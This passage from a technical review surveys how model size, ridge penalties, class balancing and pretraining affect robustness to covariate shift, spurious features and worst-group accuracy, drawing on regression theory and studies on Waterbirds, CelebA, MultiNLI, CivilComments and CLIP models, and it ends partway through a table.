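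Neither impossibility result covers a network that learns its features. Wald and colleagues believe theirs extends to nonlinear classifiers but did not prove it. There is some direct evidence that deep networks also memorise minority examples. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) reports that interventions on parts of a network, chosen by the size of their weights or gradients, substantially lowered accuracy on minority groups and barely affected the majority.

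*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) gives a reason for caution about applying the linear theory to overparameterised neural networks. Retraining only a network's last layer on held-out data often improves worst-group accuracy. The paper tested whether gradient descent's implicit bias explains this, rejected that explanation, and attributed most of the improvement to better group balance in the held-out data. How a network learns both core and spurious features during ordinary training remains an open question, which the linear model doesn't address because its inputs already include both features.

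## Regression when the test data differ from the training mixture

The max-margin results concern classifiers trained almost indefinitely. In regression with a squared loss, the fitted weights have an explicit formula, so researchers can calculate the error on test data that differ from the training data. They have done this for cases where the inputs change but the labelling rule doesn't, where two groups share one model, and where the data contain a spurious feature and training is ordinary. Extra model size appears to help in some of these calculations and hurt in others.

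### Inputs that vary in new directions

Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington (2021), in *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression*, study covariate shift in which the covariance of the inputs differs between training and testing. The inputs are normally distributed with mean zero, and the labels are a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise of variance σ², with the same weights in training and testing. Let a_i be the variance of the training inputs along their i-th principal direction, and b_i the variance of the test inputs along the same direction.

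With n training examples and fewer than n inputs d, ordinary least squares has the expected error

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{d}{n-d-1}\cdot\frac1d\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{b_i}{a_i}$$

where the noise in the new label is left out, as it is in all the errors below. The errors that least squares makes in directions where the training data barely vary are costly if the test data vary a lot there.

For example, suppose the inputs come in pairs. Each input has variance 1, and the two members of a pair have a correlation of 0.9 in training and none in testing. The training variance is 1.9 in the direction of their sum and 0.1 in the direction of their difference, while the test variance is 1 in both directions. The shift therefore multiplies the error of least squares by the average of b/a, the ratio of test variance to training variance, which is about 5.3.

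Tripuraneni and colleagues call a shift hard if b_i/a_i falls as a_i rises and the total test variance is at least as large as the total training variance. The test data then put relatively more weight on the directions that training covered least, as in the example of the pairs. The definition leaves many shifts unranked, because a shift can help in some directions and hurt in others. The effect of such a shift may depend on the model.

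### Larger random-features models have a smaller gap

Their main results concern a random-features model with p features, in the limit where n, d and p grow together at fixed ratios. They assume that the true weights are random, with no preferred direction. With no ridge penalty, and with training and test inputs of the same overall scale, their formula for the error past the interpolation threshold simplifies to

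$$E(p)=A+C\,\frac{n}{p-n}$$

A and C depend on the noise, the activation function, the ratio d/n and the two covariances, but not on p. The fraction n/(p − n) also produced the peak in ordinary regression. A shift changes A and C but not the fraction, so the error falls as p grows on both shifted and unshifted data.

C is never smaller under a hard shift than under no shift, so the gap between shifted and unshifted error also narrows as p grows. The table gives the formula's values for the correlated pairs, with two training examples per input, a noise variance of 0.1 and ReLU features. A model that always predicts zero would have an error of 1 on both kinds of test data.

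| Random features (p) | Error without shift | Error with shift | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25n | 1.07 | 1.84 | 0.77 | 1.7 |
| 2n | 0.33 | 0.70 | 0.37 | 2.1 |
| 11n | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 3.5 |
| no limit | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 4.1 |

The widest model has the lowest error on both kinds of data and the smallest difference between the two errors. Tripuraneni and colleagues conclude that overparameterisation improves robustness, by which they mean that it reduces this difference. However, the shift multiplies the widest model's error by 4.1, compared with 1.7 for a model near the threshold, because extra size removes the variance peak but leaves most of the systematic error that the shift exposes.

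The formula also implies that, as the model grows, error on shifted data is a linear function of error on unshifted data. The slope is at least 1 for a hard shift and at most 1 for an easy one. In the example it is about 1.5, so when unshifted error falls by 0.10, shifted error falls by about 0.15. In a similar finding the paper cites, real image classifiers that gained one percentage point on the CIFAR-10 test set tended to gain 1.7 points on CIFAR-10.1, a shifted version. The linear relationship holds only past the threshold. Smaller models departed from it strongly, but a small penalty changed it little.

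### A penalty tuned on the wrong data can leave a peak

In ordinary regression, the best ridge penalty removes the peak in test error. Tripuraneni and colleagues found that under a shift, this depends on the data used to tune the penalty. In their calculations, the error never rose with model size when the penalty was tuned on the shifted test distribution. Tuning on the training distribution left a peak if the shift was hard enough, although it was no longer at the interpolation threshold. Users who have no data from the new setting can only tune on the training distribution.

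The two penalties become equal as the number of features grows without limit, because the best penalty is then the same for every shift that preserves the scale of the inputs. Very wide models are therefore easier to tune for an unknown shift. In this limit, the random-features model is equivalent to ridge regression on the original inputs, even if its own penalty is zero, because the nonlinear part of the activation function acts as a built-in penalty.

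The effect of model size also depends on the scale of the inputs. If the test inputs are larger or smaller overall than the training inputs, a nonlinear model's systematic error can rise and fall as features are added. Tripuraneni and colleagues point out that the common practice of standardising the inputs keeps the two scales equal.

### When fitting noise stays harmless after a shift

Benign overfitting relies on a few high-variance directions to carry the signal and a great many low-variance ones to absorb the noise. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models*, worked out when this survives a change of inputs. If k directions have high variance and R_k is the effective rank of the rest, label noise adds at most a constant times

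$$\sigma^2\left(\frac1n\sum_{i\le k}\frac{b_i}{a_i}+\frac{n}{R_k}\cdot\frac{\sum_{j>k}a_jb_j}{\sum_{j>k}a_j^2}\right)$$

Without a shift, b equals a, and the expression reduces to the usual k/n + n/R_k. A shift within the k main directions multiplies the first term by the average of b/a, as in least squares. A shift in the minor directions multiplies the second term by an average of b/a weighted by the squared training variances.

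In the earlier example with 100 training examples, five directions with variance 1 and 100,000 irrelevant directions with variance 0.0001, the two terms are 0.05 and 0.001. If the test data have 100 times more variance in every irrelevant direction, the second term rises to 0.1 and becomes larger than the first. If they instead have the same total irrelevant variance as the training data, but concentrated in 1,000 of the 100,000 directions, the second term doesn't change.

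Tang and colleagues conclude that the training data must spread their minor variance over many directions, while only the overall size of the minor variance matters in the test data. This is because the 100 training inputs span a tiny part of the irrelevant space, and a new input is almost perpendicular to them however its own variance is arranged. Earlier work had required each test variance to scale with the matching training variance.

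Similarly, the systematic part of the error stays under control if the largest minor variance grows by a factor of no more than about r_k/n, where r_k is the other effective rank, the total minor variance divided by the largest. Adding minor directions raises r_k, so in this respect a larger model tolerates a larger shift. In simulations with ten main directions and n² minor ones, the error of the minimum-norm solution fell roughly as 1/n for every shift tested, including one in which the second term's multiplier was 100, though larger shifts gave a higher error at every n.

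Tang and colleagues also give a case where ridge regression does badly with any penalty. It has a few main directions with variance 1 and about √n minor ones with variance about 1/√n, which are irrelevant to the label but have variance 1 in the test data. With 10,000 examples, ten main directions, 100 minor ones, a signal of 1 and a noise variance of 1, a rough calculation gives these errors:

| Ridge penalty | Error from shrinking the signal | Error from noise in the minor weights |
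|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.0001 |

Ridge regression uses a single penalty, which shrinks the main weights along with the minor ones, so even the best penalty leaves an error proportional to 1/√n. Principal component regression first estimates the main directions from the inputs and then fits only those. Its error is proportional to 1/n, which in this example is roughly 0.001 and comes from the noise in ten weights. In simulations, the error fell as n^(−0.99) for principal component regression and as n^(−0.48) for ridge regression with the best penalty.

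This case has far fewer input variables than training examples, so excess parameters do not cause the failure. Principal component regression also loses its advantage if the label depends on the minor directions, since it sets their weights to zero.

### Two groups, one model or two

In these shifts, all the training data come from one distribution. Subramonian and colleagues train on a mixture of two groups and calculate the error on each. In group g, the inputs are normal with covariance Σ_g, and the label is x·w_g plus noise of variance σ_g². The groups can differ in size, inputs, noise and labelling rule. The model is

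$$f(x)=x^\top S\eta$$

where S is a random, fixed d × m matrix and training chooses only the m numbers in η, with a ridge penalty. This is a two-layer network with a linear activation. The theory describes the limit of large samples through the ratios φ = d/n and ψ = m/n, together with φ_g = d/n_g and ψ_g = m/n_g for a group with n_g examples.

Subramonian and colleagues label the model overparameterised when ψ exceeds 1. But the model can only produce linear functions of its d inputs, so it can fit arbitrary labels only when both d and m are at least n. This explains why many of their curves have no peak at m = n.

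Each group's error, measured against its own true rule, is the sum of a squared bias and a variance:

$$R_g(f)\approx B_g(f)+V_g(f),\qquad V_g(f)=\sigma_1^2\,c_{1g}+\sigma_2^2\,c_{2g}$$

The coefficients c_{jg} measure how much the label noise of group j affects predictions for group g, and each group's noise affects predictions for both groups. The bias also depends on how far the two labelling rules differ. These quantities follow from a system of equations with six unknowns, which usually has to be solved numerically.

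If each group has its own model instead, the formulas can be simple. With no penalty, fewer inputs than examples (d < n_g) and at least as many random features as inputs (m ≥ d), the bias is zero and the error is

$$R_g(f_g)\approx\sigma_g^2\,\frac{\varphi_g}{1-\varphi_g}$$

The model size m does not appear, so further features change nothing.

To separate the effect of sharing a model from differences already in the data, Subramonian and colleagues compare two gaps:

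$$\mathrm{ODD}=|R_2(f)-R_1(f)|,\qquad \mathrm{EDD}=|R_2(f_2)-R_1(f_1)|,\qquad \mathrm{ADD}=\frac{\mathrm{ODD}}{\mathrm{EDD}}$$

The observed difficulty disparity (ODD) is the gap between the groups under one shared model. The expected difficulty disparity (EDD) is the gap when each group has its own model. ADD is ODD divided by EDD, and a value above 1 means that the shared model amplifies the disparity.

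For example, two groups might each have 500 examples, with the same 100 inputs and labelling rule but noise variances of 0.05 and 0.25. Separate models have errors of about 0.013 and 0.063. A shared model has twice the data and an average noise variance of 0.15, so its error is about 0.017 for both groups. ODD and ADD are then both zero, although the group with less noisy labels does slightly worse than it would with its own model.

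Subramonian and colleagues saw this pattern in small convolutional networks trained on handwritten digits coloured red or green at random. They flipped 5% of the labels for red digits and 25% for green digits. As training went on, the gap in error between the colours stayed small when one network was trained on both, but became much larger when a separate network was trained on each.

### Where amplification peaks

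The paper's phase diagram shows the three measures for a range of φ and ψ. The setting has 10,000 examples split equally between the groups, almost no penalty, inputs with twice the variance in one group as in the other, and a different labelling rule for each group. ADD exceeds 1 in several regions, so a shared model can amplify disparity even when the groups are the same size and there is no spurious correlation.

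With enough inputs, the gap between separate models peaks at m = 5,000, where each model can just fit its own 5,000 examples. The gap under the shared model peaks at m = 10,000. Their ratio, ADD, therefore dips below 1 near m = 5,000 and peaks near m = 10,000. The dip occurs because the separate models perform worst there, so it is no reason to choose a shared model with 5,000 features. ADD does not measure whether either group has a low error.

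Past the peak, the result depends on how the number of inputs compares with the number of examples. When there are more inputs than examples, ADD levels off above 1, so very large shared models still amplify disparity. When there are clearly fewer inputs, the gap under the shared model falls with model size and then levels off. When the two numbers are nearly equal, the shared model does worst, and the gap grows with model size before levelling off at a much higher value.

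Regularisation and training time change these results. When there are three inputs for every four examples, ADD is close to 1 at every model size if the penalty is strong or training is short. As the penalty weakens, ADD rises for most models with ψ above 1 and falls for most with ψ below 1. Subramonian and colleagues suggest searching for a penalty or stopping time that balances overall error against amplification.

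They also varied the width of the last hidden layer in the digit network. The gap between colours under the shared network appeared to fall and then level off, as their theory predicts when there are fewer inputs than examples. The two groups were the same size and had equally noisy labels, so this experiment does not test a small or atypical group.

### A minority with its own interpolation threshold

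For the small-group case, Subramonian and colleagues gave the majority 90% of the examples (360 in simulations with 400) and used the same labelling rule for both groups. Some inputs, which they call core, vary in both groups, while the rest, which they call extraneous, vary only in the minority.

The minority's error can peak long before the model can fit the whole training set. Suppose there are 200 inputs, half of them core. The majority examples determine at most 100 combinations of the weights in η. With m = 140 random features, 40 combinations remain, and only the 40 minority examples provide information about them. The model then has just enough freedom to fit every minority label, so the minority reaches an interpolation threshold while the majority remains far from one. These 40 combinations don't affect predictions for the majority, so its error has no matching peak.

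The same count gives the location of the peak for other numbers of inputs.

| Model | Inputs (half of them core) | Model size m at the minority's peak |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the minority alone | 200 | 40 |
| Shared | 200 | 140 |
| Shared | 400 | 240 |
| Shared | 800 | 400 |

This agrees with what Subramonian and colleagues report from their theory and simulations. The peak moves to larger models as the number of inputs grows, until it reaches m = n. When nearly all inputs are core, only the peak at m = n remains. A practitioner who looks for double descent only in the average error, or only near the model size where training error reaches zero, could miss the minority's peak.

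Beyond the peak, a gap in error between the groups can remain at any model size. In the example with 200 inputs, the regression formulas for a single distribution give an error of about 0.39 for the majority and 1.39 for the minority when m is very large. In these units the noise variance is 1, and predicting zero for the minority would give an error of 1.1. A model that ignored the extraneous inputs would have an error of about 0.49 on the minority, because those inputs account for only 0.1 of the minority's signal. The large model instead uses them to fit the noise in the 40 minority labels.

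More parameters can't close this gap because they add no information about the 100 extraneous weights. Subramonian and colleagues found a smaller gap when more of the inputs were core. They present the gap as support for the 2020 results on Waterbirds and CelebA, but the mechanism is different. Their extraneous inputs affect the minority's labels, so they are not spurious features. The model does worse on the minority because it has too few examples to learn how to use these inputs, not because it learned a shortcut from the majority.

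### Measuring reliance on a spurious feature

*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) studies a spurious feature under ERM without group weights. Each input has a core part x_c and a spurious part x_s, each made up of d numbers. The label is a weighted sum of the core part plus noise. The spurious part is correlated with the core part, and so with the label, but adds no information about the label once the core part is known.

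To measure how much a trained model f relies on the spurious part, they replace the core part with one from an unrelated example:

$$\mathcal C=\mathrm{Cov}\big(f(\tilde x_c,x_s),\,y\big)$$

Here x̃_c is an independent draw of the core part, and y is the label paired with the original x_c. For a photograph of a boat on blue water, the test replaces the boat with a random object and keeps the water. If the output still varies with the label "boat", the model must be responding to the water. A model that ignores the background has a covariance of zero.

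Least squares without a penalty has no such reliance on average when there are more examples than inputs. If Z is the data matrix, θ the true weights and ε the vector of label noise, the fitted weights are

$$\hat\theta=(Z^\top Z)^{-1}Z^\top y=\theta+(Z^\top Z)^{-1}Z^\top\varepsilon$$

The true weights on the spurious part are zero, and the remaining term contains only label noise, which is as likely to push a weight up as down. Any single fit therefore gives some weight to the background, but C averages to exactly zero across fits. With many more examples than inputs, C is also close to zero in almost every individual fit.

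A ridge penalty introduces a consistent reliance. If two inputs are strongly correlated, the model can split the weight between them at little cost in accuracy, and two moderate weights have a smaller sum of squares than one large weight. Bombari and Mondelli show that for large samples C is close to

$$\theta^\top\Sigma\,(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}P_s\,\Sigma\,\theta$$

Σ is the covariance of the inputs, and P_s is the matrix that keeps only the spurious inputs. τ is the strength of the penalty after allowing for the limited sample. It is somewhat larger than the nominal penalty λ, which is added to the average squared error, not the total.

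The table applies this to the earlier correlated pairs, but each pair now has one core and one spurious member, and the true weight on the core member is 1. The last two columns leave out the error from noise in the fitted weights.

| τ | Core weight | Spurious weight | C | Error with the training correlation | Error with no correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
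| 0.07 | 0.78 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.72 | 0.84 |

Reliance rises with the penalty until about τ = 0.44, then falls because a very strong penalty shrinks every weight. At τ = 0.07 the model has very little extra error on data like its training set, but its extra error is about nine times as large when the correlation disappears.

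This complicates the advice to tune the ridge penalty. Bombari and Mondelli prove that, with uncorrelated core inputs of equal variance and enough examples per input, the penalty with the lowest ordinary test error lies in the range where C is positive and still rising with the penalty. Tuning on held-out data from the training distribution will therefore select a model that relies to some extent on the spurious feature, because that feature helps predict labels there.

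The researchers used CIFAR-10 photographs of boats and trucks to test the effect of background simplicity. Backgrounds are easy to learn because they vary in a few dominant ways. When the researchers spread the backgrounds' variance more evenly, the models relied less on the backgrounds and their ordinary test loss rose.

### Wide random-features models act as if penalised

Bombari and Mondelli trained overparameterised two-layer networks on coloured digits and on the boats and trucks. The networks relied on the spurious feature even when the penalty λ was close to zero, as the substantial value of C showed. To explain this, Bombari and Mondelli studied a random-features model with p features.

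Their theorem requires p to grow faster than n log⁴ n, the number of inputs to grow in proportion to n, and an activation function that is nonlinear and odd (such as tanh). Under these conditions, the prediction of the random-features model for a new input approaches that of linear regression with the penalty

$$\tilde\lambda=\frac{2d}{n}\cdot\frac{\tilde\mu^2}{\mu_1^2}+\frac{2d}{p}\cdot\frac{\lambda}{\mu_1^2}$$

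There are 2d inputs in total. The coefficient μ₁ measures the linear part of the activation function, and μ̃² is the combined size of its nonlinear parts. For a fixed λ, the second term vanishes as p grows. The first term does not depend on λ or p, so a wide model with no penalty behaves like a linear model with a positive penalty.

The nonlinear part of each random feature behaves like noise unrelated to the label. With very many features, this noise gives each training example its own direction, much like the irrelevant directions in benign overfitting. Fitting the training data through those directions shrinks the weights on the useful ones, which acts as a built-in penalty. Tripuraneni and colleagues derived the same penalty in their infinite-width limit.

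In the main example, d = 400 and n = 2,000, so there are 0.4 inputs per training example. For tanh, Bombari and Mondelli put the ratio μ̃²/μ₁² at about 0.1 and the effective penalty at about 0.05 (the rounded ratio gives 0.04). With pairs correlated at 0.9, a penalty of 0.05 corresponds to the row with τ = 0.07 in the table. An almost linear activation function had an effective penalty of only about 0.005, and the model's reliance on the spurious feature was close to zero. Models of the same size can therefore differ greatly in how much they rely on the spurious feature, depending on their activation functions.

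The theorem describes only very wide models, so it does not give a curve of C against width or cover models near the interpolation threshold. Once the model is wide enough, further width has almost no effect on C. The result therefore supports the claim that wide random-features models rely on spurious features under ERM, but not the claim that each increase in width increases this reliance.

### Why the answers differ

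The measure C and the shift studied by Tripuraneni and colleagues are closely related. Swapping in an unrelated core part removes the correlation between core and spurious inputs while the labelling rule stays the same, which is a covariate shift. For the correlated pairs it is a hard one. The infinitely wide ReLU model in the earlier table corresponds to τ = 0.26, so it has a C of about 0.27, and most of its error of 0.32 on shifted data comes from dividing the weight between the two members of each pair. (The earlier errors still hold when only one member of each pair matters, because the two members are interchangeable.)

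A very wide random-features model is more robust than one near the threshold, but it relies on the spurious feature more than least squares does. These findings are compatible because they compare the wide model with different models. Tripuraneni and colleagues vary the number of random features past the threshold, where the built-in penalty is always present. Bombari and Mondelli compare a very wide model, which has that penalty, with unpenalised linear regression.

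Zero covariance also does not guarantee low error after the shift. The table compares least squares with the infinitely wide model on the correlated pairs, with two examples per input.

| Noise variance | Model | C | Error without shift | Error with shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Least squares | 0 | 0.10 | 0.53 |
| 0.1 | Infinitely wide | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| 0.01 | Least squares | 0 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
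| 0.01 | Infinitely wide | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.28 |

When the labels are noisy, least squares does worse than the wide model after the shift. It does not systematically rely on the spurious feature, but its weights on the correlated inputs are very uncertain. With cleaner labels, this uncertainty matters less than the wide model's reliance on the spurious feature. Whether the wide model's built-in penalty does harm therefore depends on the noise as well as the shift.

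The studies also define harm differently. Tripuraneni and colleagues average the error over one new test distribution, while Subramonian and colleagues compare the errors of two groups. A larger model could lower both groups' errors and still widen the gap between them, which would be an improvement by the first measure but harm by the second. None of the three studies reports the worst-group error of a classifier, and Bombari and Mondelli only note that C is related to it.

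The theories also differ from the simulation by Sagawa and colleagues in what ERM learns without overparameterisation. In the simulation, the classifier with the lowest average error relied heavily on the spurious feature, because the core features are noisy measurements of the label and the spurious feature adds information. In Bombari and Mondelli's model, the core part already contains all the information the inputs hold about the label, so the spurious part is redundant. Real photographs may be closer to the simulation, for instance when a bird is small or blurred and the water behind it is a useful clue. In that case, removing the penalty would not stop the classifier from relying on the spurious feature.

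## Model size in pretrained networks and vision-language models

People who need an image or text classifier usually take a network already trained on a large general dataset (pretraining) and continue training it on their own, smaller dataset (fine-tuning). The 2020 experiments on CelebA and Waterbirds used a small network trained from random weights and a linear classifier on frozen features, so they do not show whether a larger model increases worst-group error when it is fine-tuned.

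Larger pretrained networks have usually learned better features in pretraining than smaller ones, so studies that compare networks of different sizes measure the combined effect of parameter count and feature quality.

### Larger networks trained with ERM

Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, trained networks with ERM and no group weights. Their image models were ResNets with 18 to 152 layers, VGG networks with 11 to 19 layers, and narrowed versions of ResNet18 and MobileNet, a network designed for phones. Their text models were versions of BERT with 2 to 12 layers and widths from 128 to 768. They trained the ResNets and BERTs both from pretrained weights and from scratch.

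One of their four tasks, MultiNLI, uses text. A model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second (entailment), contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" are common in the contradictions, so a model can use them as a shortcut, and it then fails on entailments that contain a negation. Another task is to predict whether the person in a CelebA portrait is wearing lipstick, with earrings as the spurious attribute.

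| Task | Smallest group (share of training set) | Worst-group error of larger pretrained networks | Worst-group error of larger networks trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on land (1.2%) | lower | about the same |
| CelebA, hair colour | Blond man (0.9%) | about the same | about the same |
| CelebA, lipstick | Earrings but no lipstick (2.8%) | about the same | about the same |
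| MultiNLI | Entailment with a negation (0.7%) | lower | about the same |

Increasing model size did not raise worst-group error in any of these series, and it lowered it only in pretrained networks. On Waterbirds, the worst-group error of the pretrained ResNet152 was about 18% lower than that of the pretrained ResNet18. The paper does not state whether this is a relative reduction or a difference in percentage points. It also gives a worst-group error of about 60% for ERM on Waterbirds, without naming the network. If the ResNet18 had a similar error, the ResNet152 would misclassify about 42% of its worst group if the reduction is in percentage points, or about 49% if it is relative.

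Neither result is good compared with the worst-group error of about 15% that Pham and colleagues quote for group DRO on the same data. They recommend larger pretrained models only when the groups of the training examples are unknown, and group DRO otherwise.

These comparisons are between networks that already interpolate, and do not cross the interpolation threshold. Pham and colleagues trained every network until its training accuracy was at or close to 100%, so even the smallest could fit the data. The ResNet18 has about 11 million parameters, more than 2,000 for each Waterbirds training image.

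They also repeated the 2020 set-ups with ERM, varying the width of a ResNet10 on CelebA and the number of random features on Waterbirds. These series start with very small models, so they probably do cross the threshold. Worst-group error fell slightly on the CelebA hair task and then levelled off. On Waterbirds it also fell, then stayed around 50% beyond 1,000 features.

### How this fits the 2020 results

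Sagawa and colleagues found that increasing model size hurt performance on the worst group when they trained with reweighting. Their ERM models did badly on that group at every size, which agrees with the ERM curves of Pham and colleagues.

Pham and colleagues found that larger pretrained networks did better on Waterbirds and MultiNLI. Their networks trained from scratch, with the same range of sizes and the same objective, did not improve with size. The gain must therefore depend on what the larger networks learned in pretraining, since the extra parameters alone do not explain it.

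Pham and colleagues used the same learning rate, weight decay and number of epochs for every size within a series. This is one weakness, because settings that suit a ResNet18 may not suit a ResNet152. Tuning each size separately could show a benefit or harm from size that is missing from the flat curves. They left the effect of pretraining itself for later work.

### What pretraining contributes

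Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, trained 78 models on Waterbirds and 78 on CelebA with ERM, varying the architecture, size and pretraining. If better features reliably helped the worst group, the models with the highest average accuracy should also have had the highest worst-group accuracy.

Models with higher average accuracy often did not have higher worst-group accuracy. On Waterbirds, many models had a worst-group accuracy of about 20% regardless of their average accuracy. On CelebA, the best worst-group accuracy was 51%, from a ResNet-101 with an average accuracy of 95.5%. ConvNeXt XLarge, a larger and more modern convolutional network, had a higher average accuracy of 96.2% but a lower worst-group accuracy.

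Izmailov and colleagues replaced each model's last layer with one fitted to held-out data in which all groups were the same size. Worst-group accuracy then rose in line with average accuracy on both datasets. The stronger pretrained networks therefore contained more information about the core feature, but the last layer trained with ERM did not always use it.

Pretraining can teach a network most of what Waterbirds requires, which complicates Pham and colleagues' result on that dataset. An ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 that had never trained on Waterbirds had a worst-group accuracy of 88.2% with a new last layer, and fine-tuning raised it only to 92.9%. A ConvNeXt Large pretrained on ImageNet-22k, a larger dataset whose classes include many of the bird species in Waterbirds, went from 94.0% to 94.3%. Izmailov and colleagues advise against using Waterbirds as the main test of feature learning,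 especially after large-scale pretraining.

Pretraining matters less on CelebA than on Waterbirds. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) reports a worst-group accuracy of 85% on CelebA for a network trained from random weights and then given a new last layer. Izmailov and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 trained from scratch was not competitive on Waterbirds, which has fewer than 5,000 training images, but came much closer to the pretrained networks on CelebA, which has more than 160,000. This may be why Pham and colleagues found that larger pretrained networks helped on Waterbirds but not on CelebA.

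*Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (2024) proposes, as a rule of thumb, that pretraining can help a model handle inputs unlike any in its fine-tuning data but does not correct failures caused by bias in that data. For example, a network that can already recognise ducks still gains from using the background if 95% of the ducks in its fine-tuning data are on water.

Pretraining can even add spurious features. *ModelDiff* (2022) compared Waterbirds classifiers trained with and without ImageNet pretraining. The pretrained networks had learned to treat human faces in the background as a sign of a landbird. However, pasting a small yellow square onto a test image raised the probability of "landbird" by 12% in networks trained from scratch and lowered it in pretrained ones.

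### Balancing the classes during fine-tuning

LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, found that whether larger pretrained models help the worst group depends on how the classes are balanced. A class is all the examples with one label, such as all blond people, so balancing classes does not require group labels.

They fine-tuned six sizes of ConvNeXt-V2, from 3.4 to 87.7 million parameters, on Waterbirds and CelebA, and five sizes of BERT, from 4.4 to 109 million, on MultiNLI and CivilComments. In CivilComments the task is to detect toxic online comments, and the spurious attribute is whether a comment mentions an identity such as a religion or gender. They ran each experiment three times and did not stop training early, so they could see the full effect of overfitting. On CelebA they trained for about three times as many steps as usual.

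The larger class outnumbers the smaller one by 3.3 to 1 on Waterbirds, 5.7 to 1 on CelebA and 7.9 to 1 on CivilComments, while MultiNLI is already balanced. LaBonte and colleagues compared four ways of balancing:

- Subsetting discards examples of the larger class at random until the classes are equal.
- Upsampling keeps all the data but draws examples of the smaller class more often.
- Upweighting multiplies the loss on the smaller class by the ratio of the class sizes.
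- Mixture balancing, their own proposal, discards part of the larger class and then upsamples the smaller one.

Upsampling and upweighting worked at first on CelebA and CivilComments, but as training continued, worst-group accuracy collapsed to no better than without balancing. LaBonte and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to the small group within the small class. On CelebA, 20 epochs of training with upsampling use each photograph of a blond person about 67 times and each of the others about 12 times. With that much repetition, the network can memorise the small group, which has only 1,387 photographs of blond men.

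The theory of separable data also predicts this collapse for upweighting, because fixed weights gradually lose their effect. Carefully tuned early stopping appeared to prevent it.

Subsetting has a lasting effect because it changes which examples the network sees, but whether it helps depends on which class the small groups belong to. On CelebA, the only very small group is blond men, in the smaller class. Subsetting kept all of them and raised their share of the training set from 0.9% to 2.9%. On Waterbirds, the larger class also contains a small group, landbirds on water. Subsetting cut that group from 184 images to about 56, and worst-group accuracy fell.

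Among Base-size models, the best worst-group accuracy was 81.1% on Waterbirds with mixture balancing, 74.1% on CelebA with subsetting, and 77.6% on CivilComments with mixture balancing. Choosing the method by worst-class accuracy, which needs no group labels, led to these same choices on all three datasets.

### Size helps when the balancing suits the data

With a suitable balancing method, larger pretrained models generally had higher worst-group accuracy. The gain was up to 12 points among models that interpolated their training data and up to 40 points among models that did not. Without balancing, or with the wrong method, worst-group accuracy stayed flat or fell as the models grew. The largest falls were on CivilComments, where LaBonte and colleagues describe a collapse in large models. Average accuracy rose with size in every case, even when worst-group accuracy fell.

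Some models in this study do cross the interpolation threshold, which LaBonte and colleagues marked as the size at which a model without class balancing first reached 100% training accuracy. Worst-group accuracy kept rising well past that size on Waterbirds and CelebA, but dropped slightly on CivilComments. They do not know why the datasets differ. They mention one possible reason, that the spurious features in Waterbirds and CelebA are not much clearer than the core ones, which made extra size less harmful in the 2020 simulation.

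No BERT model reached 100% training accuracy on MultiNLI, although the largest had more than 500 parameters for every training example. The largest model's training loss did fall to about 0.01. A misclassified example has a loss of at least 0.69, so the model could still have misclassified at most about 1.4% of the training examples. If nearly zero training error counts as interpolation, the largest BERT had reached the interpolation threshold or was close to it. LaBonte and colleagues conclude that standard models do not interpolate modern language datasets, which is too broad because their own BERT models interpolated CivilComments.

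They also repeated the ResNet experiments of Pham and colleagues with class balancing. On Waterbirds, larger ResNets now improved much more. On CelebA, balancing raised worst-group accuracy at every size, but larger ResNets were still no better than smaller ones, unlike the ConvNeXt-V2 models. LaBonte and colleagues conclude that the 2021 findings were too pessimistic about the effect of size. The contrast between ResNet and ConvNeXt-V2 on CelebA suggests that the architecture or its pretraining also matters.

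Their results do not overturn those of 2020. LaBonte and colleagues describe the earlier experiments as ERM on unbalanced classes, but the models whose error rose with size were trained with group weights. Upweighting a class is a similar method, and it failed in a similar way here. The methods that did best with large models on these three datasets all discarded some of the data.

An accuracy gap between groups remains even when the classes are balanced. LaBonte and colleagues measured how much the features in a fine-tuned network's second-to-last layer vary within each group. Within a class, the smaller group's features almost always varied more along their main direction than the larger group's did. The class with the greatest imbalance in this variation usually also had the largest accuracy gap between its groups. The study examined one model size per dataset, so these measurements do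 not show whether a larger network reduces the imbalance.

### Vision-language models without fine-tuning

A vision-language model such as CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, consists of an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into a list of numbers, and training on captioned images from the web makes an image's list similar to its caption's. The model can then classify images without training on the task, which researchers call zero-shot classification. The user writes a description of each class, such as "a photo of a person with blonde hair", and the model picks the one whose list is most similar to the image's.

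In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 public models in this way. The models have 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters and were trained on 13 million to 12.8 billion image-caption pairs.

They measured average accuracy on ImageNet and worst-group accuracy on CelebA and UrbanCars. Each UrbanCars image is a composite of a car, an urban or rural background, and a second object, such as a traffic light or a cow. The model has to classify the car as urban, such as a compact, or rural, such as a pickup. The car, background and second object can each be urban or rural, which gives eight groups.

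The models in this study are not trained on task labels for hair colour or car type, so these tasks have no interpolation threshold. They might interpolate their web data, but Sarridis and colleagues used already trained models and did not measure training error.

The table gives Spearman rank correlations, which are 1 if two quantities always rise together and 0 if their rankings are unrelated. Image tokens are the patches a model divides a picture into.

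| Property of the model | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA worst-group accuracy | UrbanCars worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
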